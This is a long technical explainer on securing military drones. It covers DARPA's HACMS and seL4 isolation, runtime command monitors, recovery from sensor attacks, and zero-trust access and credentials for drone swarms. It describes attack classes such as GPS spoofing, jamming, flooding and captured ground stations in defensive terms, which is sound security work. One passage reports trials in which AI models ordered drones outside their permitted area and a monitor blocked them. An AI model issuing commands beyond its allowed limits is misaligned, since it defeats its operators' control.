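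The attack partly succeeded, because losing the camera can end a reconnaissance drone's mission. In terms of cyber resilience, the aircraft withstood the attack in a degraded state and then recovered. Recovery required a working radio link because the restart command came from the ground.

In August 2021 DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, try to take over the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, DARPA's Ray Richards told Air Force Magazine (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). The organisers had disabled flight to comply with safety rules, and the camera software was still open to attack. Testing against a wider range of attackers is useful, but a few days at a conference are a weaker test than six weeks of work by professionals with the source code.

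### Is it "unhackable"?

Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". The programme's own requirements rest on two assumptions that contradict the word.

The first is that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. They acknowledge that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The software would carry out the attacker's orders. The next case describes a monitor meant for this problem.

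The team assumed that an attacker can always jam the radio or flood the receiver with messages. Flooding can work even if every message fails authentication, because the aircraft still has to process each one. The team could therefore require the aircraft to execute authorised commands promptly only when no such attack was under way. If the link was lost, the aircraft had to follow a preset behaviour.

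The table applies the design to these and other attacks.

| Attack | Does the rebuilt software stop it? |
|---|---|
| Overlong or malformed radio message | Yes, in the rewritten components |
| Malicious camera code that looks for the keys | Yes, if the isolation holds |
| Camera code that reports a false aim | Partly, because the geo-fence limits where the aircraft can go |
| Commands from a captured ground station with valid credentials | No |
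| Jamming | No, but the aircraft has a preset response |
| Spoofed GPS signals | No |
| Tampering with the hardware | No |

DARPA also writes that "to this day" nobody has successfully hacked the system. Few people have had the chance to try hacking it on the helicopter, because only Boeing's engineers had access to that aircraft. The tests show only that no tester who started in the camera or data recorder partition of a rebuilt aircraft managed to break out of it.

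### What the work cost the engineers

Rockwell Collins reports that drivers took more debugging time than anything else, because their correctness depends on hardware whose makers seldom supply precise models and sometimes publish specifications with errors. One driver fault, which appeared only under heavy load, could eventually make the quadcopter fail. It took at least a person-month to diagnose and fix, and the team finished the fix two weeks before the second-phase demonstration. In another case, a driver's clock ran 33 per cent slow.

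The new tools also produced a memory fault of the kind they were supposed to prevent. Two programs that generated code for the helicopter used different sizes for the same piece of data. One reserved 67 bytes for it, but the other filled 300 bytes with zeros, which overwrote other memory and crashed the program. Ivory's checks relied on Ivory having generated all the code involved, and the C tools that combined the two outputs did not detect the mismatch.

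Everyday work became slower too. Rebuilding the helicopter's software after a change could take more than 20 minutes. Engineers who found an error in generated code had to trace it back to the original source, and the barriers between partitions sometimes made debugging harder. Still, Boeing's engineers did the refit with help from the researchers, so people other than the inventors could use the methods.

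### Adoption and successor programmes

The John McCain defence authorisation act directed the Pentagon to study the HACMS methods, according to Fisher. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reported that the company won a contract to apply them to US Navy programmes. DARPA says it has since used them on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Richards spoke of a "tipping point" for formal methods at the time of the DEF CON trial. Five years later, in July 2026, HACMS engineer Darren Cofer was due to tell a workshop that barriers to adoption remained in defence and aerospace companies, according to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026).

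DARPA's next programme, CASE, aimed to build security in during design. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, describes tools that let engineers deal with cybersecurity early in the development of complex systems. The current programme, PROVERS, addresses the shortage of specialists. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month effort, with its own red team, to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers.

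The PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has begun with the company's mission software for small drones. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The software needs more than one processor core, and seL4's support for multiple cores was unfinished, so the team ran only part of the software on seL4 and simulated the rest. The software is now isolated from the kernel and the outside world, but its parts inside the virtual machine are not yet isolated from one another, which is roughly where the Little Bird stood after its first phase.

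Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that by February 2025 DARPA was pushing the armed services to adopt its tools more widely. Through its Capstone programme, DARPA plans to apply them to one operational platform from each service. In June 2025 the Air Force became the first service to choose its platform, the MQ-9 Reaper, according to Breaking Defense. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* lists faster security approval and a best-practice guide among the programme's aims. ExecutiveGov reports that each project is due to run for two years and assess cost, time and expertise as well as security.

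DARPA's related *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* would help most with judging whether the methods are worth their cost. Red teams would attack a military system before and after developers applied their tools, and the scheme would also measure the effort involved. HACMS showed that the approach can work on two aircraft, but its published results don't show what the same money would have achieved if spent on ordinary security work.

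Development of seL4 has also continued outside DARPA. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 programme includes work on a throwable reconnaissance robot, Army ground vehicles and satellites, and a talk on ten years of experience at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The ground-vehicle project had reached the proof-of-concept stage. Researchers had also verified an existing network driver for a deployed system, which addresses one of the main difficulties in HACMS. Protection against timing channels was still under development. In a keynote abstract, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 blamed slow adoption partly on "a history of over-promising".

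### Proofs written by AI

AI is now reducing the cost of the proofs. In October 2026 the company reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its Claude model had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. (AI is making attacks cheaper as well, which a later case covers.)

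Collins has tested language models with its own tools. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) used the requirements for an infant incubator, a standard example in the field. An OpenAI coding model given only the requirement files worked for 33 minutes and completed no contracts. With reusable rules and feedback from the checking tools, a model completed all the tasks, producing more than 40 contracts and code that passed formal verification. The two demonstrations used different versions of the model, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. The team had not yet tried the method on its drone software.

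If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more of the old code that HACMS had to isolate, but they would still have to decide what to prove. A proof that the Little Bird's camera software always reports the camera's aim in the correct format would not have kept the helicopter inside its permitted area. To keep it there, somebody had to specify the boundary and require the software to enforce it.

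## A monitor for harmful commands from a trusted source

The software on DARPA's rebuilt helicopter carried out every command from a ground station with valid credentials, even if an enemy had captured the station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combined the same kind of isolation with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks commands or behaviour during operation and blocks any that break its rules.

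The assumed attacker controls the ground station, perhaps as a disgruntled employee, and sends correctly formatted and authenticated commands. MAVLink's message signing can't stop these commands because the attacker has the key. For example, ArduPilot can release a parachute on command. Its documentation says the drone must not be climbing at the time, but earlier researchers found that the software didn't check for this, and a release at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Other commands are harmful only in combination. Each new flight-control setting can be within its permitted range, but together the settings can leave the drone unable to cope with a gust of wind.

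*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) notes that researchers have studied attacks on ground stations less than attacks on drones and their radio links.

### Checking a sequence of commands

The monitor, called DATUM, comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025). Each rule specifies who sends a message, which values it may contain and what may follow it. Engineers write the rules in F*, a programming language that can also check proofs, and a tool turns them into a program that checks live messages. Another tool used MAVLink's published specification to generate about 8,500 lines of definitions covering hundreds of message formats.

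The rule for uploading a route shows how this works. The ground station announces how many waypoints, *N*, it will send. The drone requests them one at a time, starting from number 0, and confirms success after the last. The monitor counts the waypoints sent, *c*, and applies four conditions:

- *N* must be at least 1 and below the drone's storage limit.
- The drone may request waypoint *x* only if *x* = *c* and *c* < *N*.
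- The station may send waypoint *y* only if *y* = *x*. The monitor then adds 1 to *c*.
- The drone may confirm success only if *c* = *N*, though it may report an error earlier.

Suppose the station announces three waypoints, but a fault makes the drone accept the route after two.

| Message | *c* before | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station announces 3 waypoints | none | 3 is at least 1 and below the limit | allowed, *c* = 0 |
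| Drone requests waypoint 0 | 0 | 0 = 0 and 0 < 3 | allowed |
| Station sends waypoint 0 | 0 | 0 = 0 | allowed, *c* = 1 |
| Drone requests waypoint 1 | 1 | 1 = 1 and 1 < 3 | allowed |
| Station sends waypoint 1 | 1 | 1 = 1 | allowed, *c* = 2 |
| Drone confirms success | 2 | 2 is not 3 | violation |

An ArduPilot user reported a fault of this kind. The drone kept waypoints from a failed upload and began to follow the old route partway through a later mission. Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* that a detector that compares a drone's motion with a physical model cannot notice such a fault, because the drone flies normally along the wrong route. The group's two papers differ on whether the drone accepted too few waypoints or too many, but the rule covers both cases because the station may not send another waypoint once *c* reaches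 *N*.

In this example the violation appears only in a message from the drone, so the monitor has to check messages both to and from the drone. Blocking that message doesn't delete the incomplete route, so a full defence would also refuse the command to start the mission until an upload had succeeded. The published rule doesn't cover this.

### Keeping attackers away from the monitor

An attacker who has also broken into the drone's Linux system could send commands around the monitor. Amorim and colleagues therefore use seL4, the microkernel from the DARPA helicopter, to divide the software into two partitions. A command passes through them as follows:

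1. The network drivers, in the first partition, receive the command.
2. A small program there decodes it and writes it to a block of memory that both partitions can use.
3. A program in the second partition reads it from that memory.
4. The monitor checks it and, if it follows the rules, forwards it to the flight-control software.

seL4 isolates the partitions, so an attacker who takes over the network drivers can write any message to the shared memory but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

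This separates the monitor from the network software but not from the flight-control software, which runs in the same partition. The design assumes that no attacker has reached that partition. Both partitions run Linux in virtual machines, which seL4's security proofs did not cover at the time.

Engineers retrofit an older drone by putting its existing flight-control software in the second partition and giving it a virtual network connection that looks like the old one. The team did this with ArduPilot and PX4. The hardware may be harder to reuse, because seL4 needs memory protection that the microcontrollers in many small flight controllers lack. Those drones would need a new processor board, as the helicopter did.

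### Three attacks in simulation

The team wrote rules against three attacks: unsafe flight-control settings, a parachute release while climbing, and a route with the wrong number of waypoints. They fed the attack messages to the monitor, and it detected all three.

The test is narrow because the team already knew the attacks when it wrote the rules. The messages went straight to the monitor, so the test did not include a break-in through the network drivers. It also did not include a search for harmful sequences that the rules missed. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which a military user would need before letting the monitor block commands.

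The rules are easy to get wrong, and two of the published formulas contain mistakes. The parachute formula allows a release only at or below the minimum safe altitude, the opposite of what the text describes. The other formula limits how fast the drone may pitch forwards or backwards by multiplying three other settings together with adjustable weights. One of those settings is zero by default, which makes the limit zero, so the monitor would refuse even the standard pitch rate. With positive weights, the limit also rises as those settings rise, although a fast pitch rate is dangerous when they are high. The software may have used correct versions of the formulas.

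The delay was small. The table shows the average time a message took to arrive and the memory in use while each autopilot flew a simulated course of 25 waypoints.

| Set-up | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms, 39 MB | 1.0 ms, 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms, 71 MB | 6.7 ms, 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms, 85 MB | 6.9 ms, 135 MB |

The monitor added about 0.25 milliseconds with either autopilot, within the measurement error. Isolation added much more delay on PX4, mainly because the programs keep checking the shared memory for new messages instead of waiting for a signal. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers about nine centimetres in the six milliseconds that the two measures together added. Amorim and colleagues expect similar results on a real drone, since it would run much of the same code, but they tested only on a workstation.

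### Other monitors and where they run

DATUM uses a language that occasionally pauses programs to free unused memory, which is undesirable in flight control. In 2026 Amorim and colleagues presented Platum, which turns similar rules into a small C program that avoids these pauses and stores only a few hundred bytes of data. Platum added 4 microseconds per message, compared with 27 for DATUM without isolation, though the two tests used different computers. Platum was tested only on route uploads, again in simulation, and the team has yet to prove that the C program enforces the rules exactly.

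A monitor protects a drone only from commands that pass through it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a monitor between AI models and the drones they command. In the 62 main trials in which a model ordered a drone out of its permitted area, the monitor refused every such command, and it refused five commands during real flights. But a command from another MAVLink program doesn't go through the monitor.

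*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) proposes running a detector on the mission computer because the flight controller has little spare capacity. The detector monitors commands on their way to the flight controller and can respond by sending the drone home. An attacker who takes over the mission computer might be able to disable the detector, unless something like seL4 protects it.

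NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors on real drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes one that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitor's C code was correct and used randomised tests as evidence that it would not crash or use too much time or memory. The monitor only gave warnings, so its flights don't show what happens when a monitor blocks a command.

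### Recovering in flight

A command monitor can't correct a false sensor reading or remove malicious code that is already running. The drone has to recover from those problems in flight.

A drone can carry a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify. The main controller flies the mission, and decision software switches to the backup when the drone nears an unsafe state. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, called Simplex, from a 2001 paper to later work on aircraft and spacecraft. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lists several variants, including one that tries to reduce unnecessary switches to the backup.

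The backup controller has to take over early enough to succeed. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 5), or 22.5 metres, to stop. If engineers can guarantee only 3 m/s², the backup has to take over 37.5 metres before the boundary, and the main controller loses 15 metres that may have been safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce this loss by calculating the safe region during operation and choosing among several backup controllers.

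A backup controller is little use if it relies on the same false sensor readings. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a model to predict what each sensor should show, and replacing a sensor's reading with the prediction when the two differ by more than a set threshold. In the paper's example, an attack makes a drone's gyroscopes report a roll that isn't happening. Without the defence, the flight controller tries to correct the roll and flips the drone over.

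The estimate drifts, so it can replace the sensor only for a limited time. Like the residual test for GPS, the comparison can miss an error that stays below the threshold. Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker can't keep the error that small, because doing so would require knowing the drone's internal readings hundreds of times a second.

Some later methods stopped using all of a drone's sensors as soon as they detected an attack. In one test, a drone using such a method climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and later landed 15 metres from its destination. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that identified which sensors were under attack and replaced only those. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it set a useful benchmark. The system recovered in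 93 per cent of cases across four real and two simulated vehicles. Its diagnosis had a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and it started a quarter as many needless recoveries as the alternatives.

A drone can avoid crashing and still end up somewhere dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) showed in *SpecGuard* that an older recovery method kept a drone in the air after an attack but flew it at 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum. They trained a controller to stay within such limits, and it recovered in 92 per cent of cases and avoided breaking them in 87.5 per cent.

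Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, replaced the drone's inertial sensors with a model that estimates tilt from position, heading and the speed of each propeller, which cheap sensors measure. When the system detects an attack, the drone brakes, hovers and then resumes its mission. The team tested it in simulation and on real drones. The method still needs a trustworthy position, so it would not help if someone were spoofing GPS at the same time.

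*REFLEX* (2026) reports more recent flight results, from collisions rather than cyberattacks. Soft-framed drones flew into a wall at about 5 metres per second. The recovery software regained control after 19 of 22 impacts, compared with 1 of 14 for the standard PX4 autopilot. The results are relevant because the impact left the standard autopilot with a false estimate of the drone's motion, as a sensor attack can. All three failures came after the recovery software had handed control back, so tests of recovery from attacks should also cover the return to normal flight.

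### Restarting, landing and returning

If malicious code gets onto the flight controller, the controller needs to restart from a clean copy of its software. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) describes a scheme in which the drone saves that copy in protected memory before it connects to a network. Later, a timer that the attacker can't alter triggers a reload. The drone then flies in a secure mode, disconnected from the network, until it is safe to continue the mission.

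PX4 takes about 1.5 seconds to restart on a quadcopter, according to *FIRED* (2017). If the motors stopped for that long, the drone would fall ½ × 9.81 × 1.5², or about 11 metres. Loading a snapshot of the software from just after start-up is faster, but if the snapshot includes the route, the operator can't change the route in flight.

A restart also leaves the original weakness in place, so the attacker can return. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) describes a test on a laboratory helicopter in which malicious code became active as soon as each protected period ended. The helicopter spent most of its time rebooting or in these protected periods, which would leave little time for a mission.

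If the drone can't continue safely, it can abandon the mission and hover, land or fly home. PX4 can also stop the motors, according to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026). These fallbacks are less reliable when the attack has corrupted the drone's position estimate. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) uses a predicted altitude to bring a drone back up after false GPS signals have made it descend. Planners still have to choose safe areas before the mission, and an area may no longer be safe when the drone needs it. The team proposes having an AI model choose a landing site from the camera image and a separate program check the choice, but has not yet evaluated the idea.

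### False alarms and slow attacks

A skilled operator might open the parachute in forward flight, against the rules, to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor could block this. They accept this drawback because the monitor also protects against operators' mistakes, and engineers can adjust the rules to suit a crew's experience.

Looser rules make slow attacks easier. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated false signals that moved the reported positions of a whole swarm together, so the distances between the drones still looked right. When the positions shifted by one centimetre per second, the error reached 3.6 metres after 400 seconds, which matters little in open sky but could cause a crash near a building. Checking some of the drones against an independent position reference reduced the error to about half a metre.

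False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitor is fairly accurate, because most flights are not under attack. Suppose an enemy attacks one flight in 100, and a monitor detects 96 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal flights. Over 1,000 flights, it would detect about ten attacks and raise about 50 false alarms. If every alarm ended the mission, the unit would abandon about 50 normal missions to stop about ten attacks, and crews would probably start ignoring the monitor or switching it off.

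Some rules can be stricter than others. The monitor can always refuse an incomplete route, because nobody needs to fly one. An early parachute release is occasionally the right decision, so asking for confirmation may be better than refusing it. When a sensor looks suspicious, the drone can use the model's estimate for a few seconds and abandon the mission only if the disagreement continues, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive.

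### Who may override the monitor in combat?

An operator may need to break a rule in an emergency, for example by leaving the permitted area to avoid a missile. An override button at the ground station would allow this, but an enemy who had taken control of the station could press it too, and the monitor is there to guard against that possibility.

A second person could approve the exception from a separate device with its own key. This would protect against one captured station or one disloyal operator, but approval might come too late and could not reach the drone if the link were jammed. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose enforcing human approval in a programmable chip so that software cannot skip it. They have not built a prototype, and someone would still have to decide whose approval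 counts.

It is probably safest for commanders to decide before take-off which rules a second person may lift and for how long. Each approval should cover a single rule and expire quickly, so that a stolen one doesn't disable the whole monitor. The drone should also keep enforcing its rules when it loses contact, so that an enemy can't loosen them by jamming the link.

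## A drone testbed for zero trust when the network fails

A runtime monitor can check whether a command is safe, but drones that work together also have to decide whose requests to accept. In an office, a central server makes that decision. Arculus, a research system from the University of Missouri, adapts zero trust to groups of drones with intermittent connectivity. It gives each drone permissions for its current task, estimates the risk of each request, and applies stricter checks to riskier ones. The team has tested it in simulation and on a small hardware testbed. The published work gives much less detail on how a drone decides whether to accept a request when it can't reach the central policy manager.

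### Permissions tied to a task

Many organisations assign permissions by role. A reconnaissance drone can then use every service that any reconnaissance drone might need, for as long as it has that role. In Arculus, the role sets only the outer limit. Within that limit, the system opens a connection when a task needs it and closes it afterwards. *AI-driven Cyber Defense for Drone Mission Recovery at the Tactical Warfighting Edge* (Calyam, Chadha and colleagues) calls this just-in-time access.

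Suppose a role grants a drone six permissions for a 30-minute flight, or 180 permission-minutes. If the drone's task needs two of the permissions for 20 minutes each, it uses 40. The mission doesn't need the other 140, or 78 per cent, but an attacker who takes over the drone can use them.

The Missouri team compared the two methods over 30 hours while gradually adding drones, and measured the share of unneeded permissions. Poduvu (2024) reports in the thesis *Low-overhead zero trust for communication and computation tasks in tactical edge networks* that the task-based method avoided excessive privileges. This result was almost guaranteed, because task permissions are by design a subset of role permissions. The comparison also did not measure how many attacks each method stopped. The task-based method requires someone to list correctly what each task needs, since a missing permission could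 stop a drone halfway through its work.

### One request, from drone to decision

Suppose a supply drone has strayed from its route and asks a surveillance drone for video. Poduvu, Saghaian N. E. and colleagues, in *Risk-based Zero Trust Scale for Tactical Edge Network Environments*, describe how the system would handle such a request:

1. The request goes to the policy decision point, which compares the supply drone's distance from the control station, data rate and energy use with the averages for the group.
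2. The software finds the past records with the most similar deviations and counts how many involved each of three attacks. In a flooding attack, a drone swamps the network with traffic. In a faking attack, it overstates its remaining energy so that others route data through it. The third attack is physical capture, and the sign of it is an unusual location.
3. A Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked events, turns these counts into a risk score.
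4. The system adjusts the score for the importance of the surveillance drone and the computing power available, and converts it to a grade from A to E.
5. The supply drone has to pass the checks for that grade before it gets the video.

Each of the three attacks may or may not be under way, which gives eight combinations. The risk score adds them up:

risk = sum over all combinations of P(combination) × P(attack succeeds, given that combination)

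Suppose 14 of the 20 most similar records involved an attempted capture and none involved the other attacks. The probability of capture is then 0.7. If attacks succeeded in 85 per cent of capture cases and 5 per cent of cases with none of the three signs, the risk is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.61. The other six combinations of signs have a probability of zero.

The final score is risk × load factor × importance × 100. For the two most important tiers of drone, the load factor is always 1. For the others it is 1/(1 + e^−*c*), where *c* is the free processing capacity in billions of cycles, so it falls towards 0.5 as the processor fills up. One of the team's simulations had a risk of about 0.61 and 2.2 billion free cycles:

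| Drone receiving the request | Importance | Load factor | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, such as surveillance | 1.5 | 1 | 92 | A |
| Tier 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 76 | B |
| Tier 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 55 | B |
| Tier 4, such as weather monitoring | 0.8 | 0.90 | 44 | C |

The request for surveillance video gets grade A. For this grade, the team proposes analysing the drone's behaviour and sending it a challenge that only the real drone can answer. The same request to a weather sensor would need a one-time code. A grade E request needs only encryption, a digital signature and the right role.

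The scoring has several weak points. It multiplies the probabilities of the three attacks as if they were independent, although someone who has captured a drone may well use it to flood the network. Distance is a poor sign of capture for a reconnaissance drone, whose job is to fly far away, and a captor might make the drone report a false position. An attacker could also exploit the load factor by keeping the processor busy, which could cut the tier 3 score in the table from 55 to just over 30 and lower the grade from B to C. The team fixed the factor at 1 for the top two tiers to prevent this kind of attack there.

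### A slow link means fewer checks, then none

Stricter checks need more data, so the system also looks at the speed of the requesting drone's link. If the speed is at or above a set minimum, the drone gets the checks for its grade. If the speed is below the minimum but at least 80 per cent of it, the checks are slightly weaker. Below 80 per cent, the system refuses the request and makes the drone wait before trying again.

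In the simulation, a drone with a grade C request got the full checks at 85.8 megabits per second, grade D checks at 64.2, and a refusal at 56.2, so the minimum must have been between about 70 and 80 megabits per second. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, the preprint on disconnected sensing systems, assumes 0.256 megabits per second for a drone swarm. A unit could set a much lower minimum, but the rule would still help an enemy with a jammer, who could weaken the checks by slowing the link a little or lock out friendly drones by slowing it a lot.

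The simulation can't show how well the risk score detects attackers, because Poduvu and colleagues generated the attack history themselves and made attacks more likely the further a drone's figures were from the average. The score therefore necessarily rose with those deviations. They call the overhead low and announce measurements of throughput and delay, but report none.

Research on other mobile networks suggests that overhead depends heavily on the type of cryptography. *Mobile Ad Hoc Networks in a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Oshiro, Shaffer and Singh, cites a simulation in which each device used public-key methods to sign and check every routing message. The average packet grew by 183 per cent, and delay rose by 146 per cent in larger networks. A protocol that used secret keys loaded before deployment added negligible delay.

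### The testbed and the threats tried

The hardware testbed runs on small, cheap computers with open-source software for authentication, monitoring and keeping programs apart. It also has decoy services that report break-in attempts. The main scenario is a stealthy reconnaissance and resupply mission, and Poduvu also covers low batteries, physical hijacking and a network that splits in two.

Calyam and colleagues demonstrated two attacks using hardware. In one, a drone changed its path after receiving false GPS signals. In the other, an attacker flooded the network, and the monitoring software raised an alert so that the system could block the attacker's network address. The team reports no detection rates, false alarms or recovery times for either demonstration. Blocking a network address would also do nothing against a radio jammer.

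The team trained software by trial and error in simulation to decide whether a drone that has lost contact with its ground station should continue, return or divert to an emergency landing spot. The software considers the drone's position, how much of the mission is complete and how close the drone is to enemy surveillance. When the team rewarded the software more for finishing the mission, the drone tended to complete more missions but survive less often. Larger batteries and larger trusted zones improved both mission completion and survival. Commanders would have to choose the balance between the two before take-off, because it determines how readily a disconnected drone risks capture.

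This software decides where a disconnected drone goes, but the drone also has to decide which requests to accept. *[Arculus] Low Overhead Zero Trust Solution for the Tactical Warfighting Edge* (Calyam, Chadha and colleagues, 2024) describes a central policy manager and a commander who approves some requests. A drone without a link can reach neither. The later presentation describes separate groups of vetted devices, each with its own authentication rules, which is closer to what a disconnected drone needs. It still lists automatically adjusting the checks to battlefield conditions as future work.

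### Moving the decision aboard

A disconnected drone needs its own policy decision point. Oshiro and colleagues also argue that local decisions reduce radio traffic, which makes a unit harder for the enemy to detect. They warn that some equipment can't take part directly. A loitering munition, for example, may have no way to connect to a local enforcement point and would need a gateway.

The local decision point needs rules that nobody has altered. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, command, legal and safety officials sign a package of rules before the mission. The drone can check their signatures without a network, and nobody may change the rules until it reconnects. Storage for 72 hours would take about 370 kilobytes, and each decision would take about 15 milliseconds on a fairly capable processor. These estimates were calculated, not measured, because nobody has built the system. The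 decision point also needs the kind of isolation that seL4 provided on DARPA's helicopter. Without it, malicious camera software could rewrite the decision point's answers.

The preprint reduces a platform's authority the longer it goes without contact. For the first 24 hours the platform keeps all its permissions. It then loses the right to recommend attacks, and after 48 hours it may only observe passively and report its status. After 72 hours it may only protect itself and send a beacon. That schedule suits a ground sensor left out for a month, but the preprint's own drone swarm flies for 8 to 12 hours, so a captured drone would keep full authority for the whole mission. Planners can change the thresholds, and for small drones they would need to set them in minutes or hours.

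### How long a credential should last

A credential is a signed statement of who a drone is and what it may do. Other drones can check the signature and the expiry time without contacting a server. A short lifetime limits how long an enemy can use a captured drone's credential, but it also locks out friendly drones during long outages.

Suppose outages last 20 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the drone renews its credential just before the link fails, the chance that the outage outlasts the credential is

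P(lockout) = e^(−lifetime / average outage)

| Credential lifetime | Outages that lock out a friendly drone | Time a captured drone may stay trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 61% | up to 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 37% | up to 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5% | up to 60 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0.2% | up to 120 minutes |

A drone that goes through five such outages has a 90 per cent chance of at least one lockout with the 20-minute credential and about a 23 per cent chance with the 60-minute one.

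The timing of renewals matters as much as the lifetime. If drones renew a 60-minute credential only when it expires, an outage can begin when it has anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes left, and the share of outages that cause a lockout rises from 5 to 32 per cent. Renewing every ten minutes ensures that at least 50 minutes remain when an outage begins and keeps that share to about 8 per cent at most, but it adds radio traffic.

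The variation in outage length matters too. Suppose nine outages in ten average 5 minutes, as when a drone passes behind a hill, and one in ten averages 155 minutes because of jamming. The average is still 20 minutes. A 20-minute credential now expires during about 10 per cent of outages and a 60-minute one during about 7 per cent. Tripling the lifetime gives an enemy 40 more minutes but saves few friendly drones. A unit should therefore measure its own outages before choosing a lifetime.

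Credential expiry protects the group only if the captured drone can't renew. If the drone is still in contact and nobody has noticed the capture, it may get a new credential each time the old one expires. Once operators notice, they can revoke the credential by telling every other drone to refuse it. But after a capture, the enemy has a good reason to jam the network, because any drone that doesn't receive the revocation will keep accepting the captured drone's credential until it expires. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (Shelby, 2026) calls revocation in disconnected environments an open problem.

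Giving every permission the same lifetime is probably a mistake. After losing contact, a drone could share its position for an hour, read another drone's video for 20 minutes and change another drone's route for only five minutes. Avoiding collisions and flying home should not depend on a credential, since a drone that loses those functions in mid-air may crash.

Every expiry time also depends on a reliable clock. An enemy who sets a captured drone's clock back could make expired permissions valid again. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* recommends a clock that detects tampering and a protected counter that can only go up. If the clock shows a time before the mission began, the platform gives up all authority and waits for manual control. This is sensible for a ground sensor, but nobody can take manual control of a drone that is out of radio range. A dead clock battery would trigger the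 same response. The drone's flight controller would need a safe default, such as landing.

### Attestation and the keys in a captured drone

Attestation can show whether someone has replaced a drone's software, which a valid credential doesn't show. When the drone starts, it computes a hash of each program it loads and stores the results in a protected chip. A second drone then sends the first a random number. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, and the second drone checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. The random number prevents an enemy from replaying an old answer.

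All of this works without a server if each drone carries the list. If half of a group has received a software update and the other half has an old list, the two halves may refuse each other. Attestation shows which programs a drone loaded, but not whether they have flaws or whether someone has since exploited one. A captured drone will also pass attestation if nobody has modified it.

The protected chip signs messages without revealing its key, so an enemy who captures the drone can use it but can't easily copy its identity to other drones. PX4's MAVLink key, however, is on a memory card, and anyone who takes the card can sign commands to every drone that uses the same key. Each drone should therefore have its own key.

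Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering. This is a good defence if the enemy opens the case, but a hard landing might also trigger it. The owners could then recover a drone without a valid identity. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* recommends that a platform without protected hardware start with minimal authority and require human approval for any consequential action, because a captor could reset its clock or counters.

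Other drones can help detect a captured one. Oshiro and colleagues describe a method for when a device doesn't get the expected confirmation that its message arrived. The devices along the route work in groups of three to find the one that is misbehaving, and the network then routes around it. This finds a drone that drops or diverts messages, but not one that relays all messages correctly while an enemy reads them. The drones could also vote on whether to keep trusting a member. In a group of four, a three-vote requirement can't be met once two drones are lost, but a two-vote requirement lets two captured drones vouch for each other.

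Much of this is still a research goal for large groups of drones. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research agenda for drone computing, lists scalable key infrastructure and decentralised trust among the things researchers have yet to establish.

### Rejoining the network

A drone that regains its link shouldn't automatically get its old permissions back, because an enemy may have controlled it while it was disconnected. It should first prove its identity and attest its software, then receive the latest revocations and rules, and only then get a new credential. If it got the credential first, it could spend several minutes cooperating with a drone that the rest of the network had already expelled.

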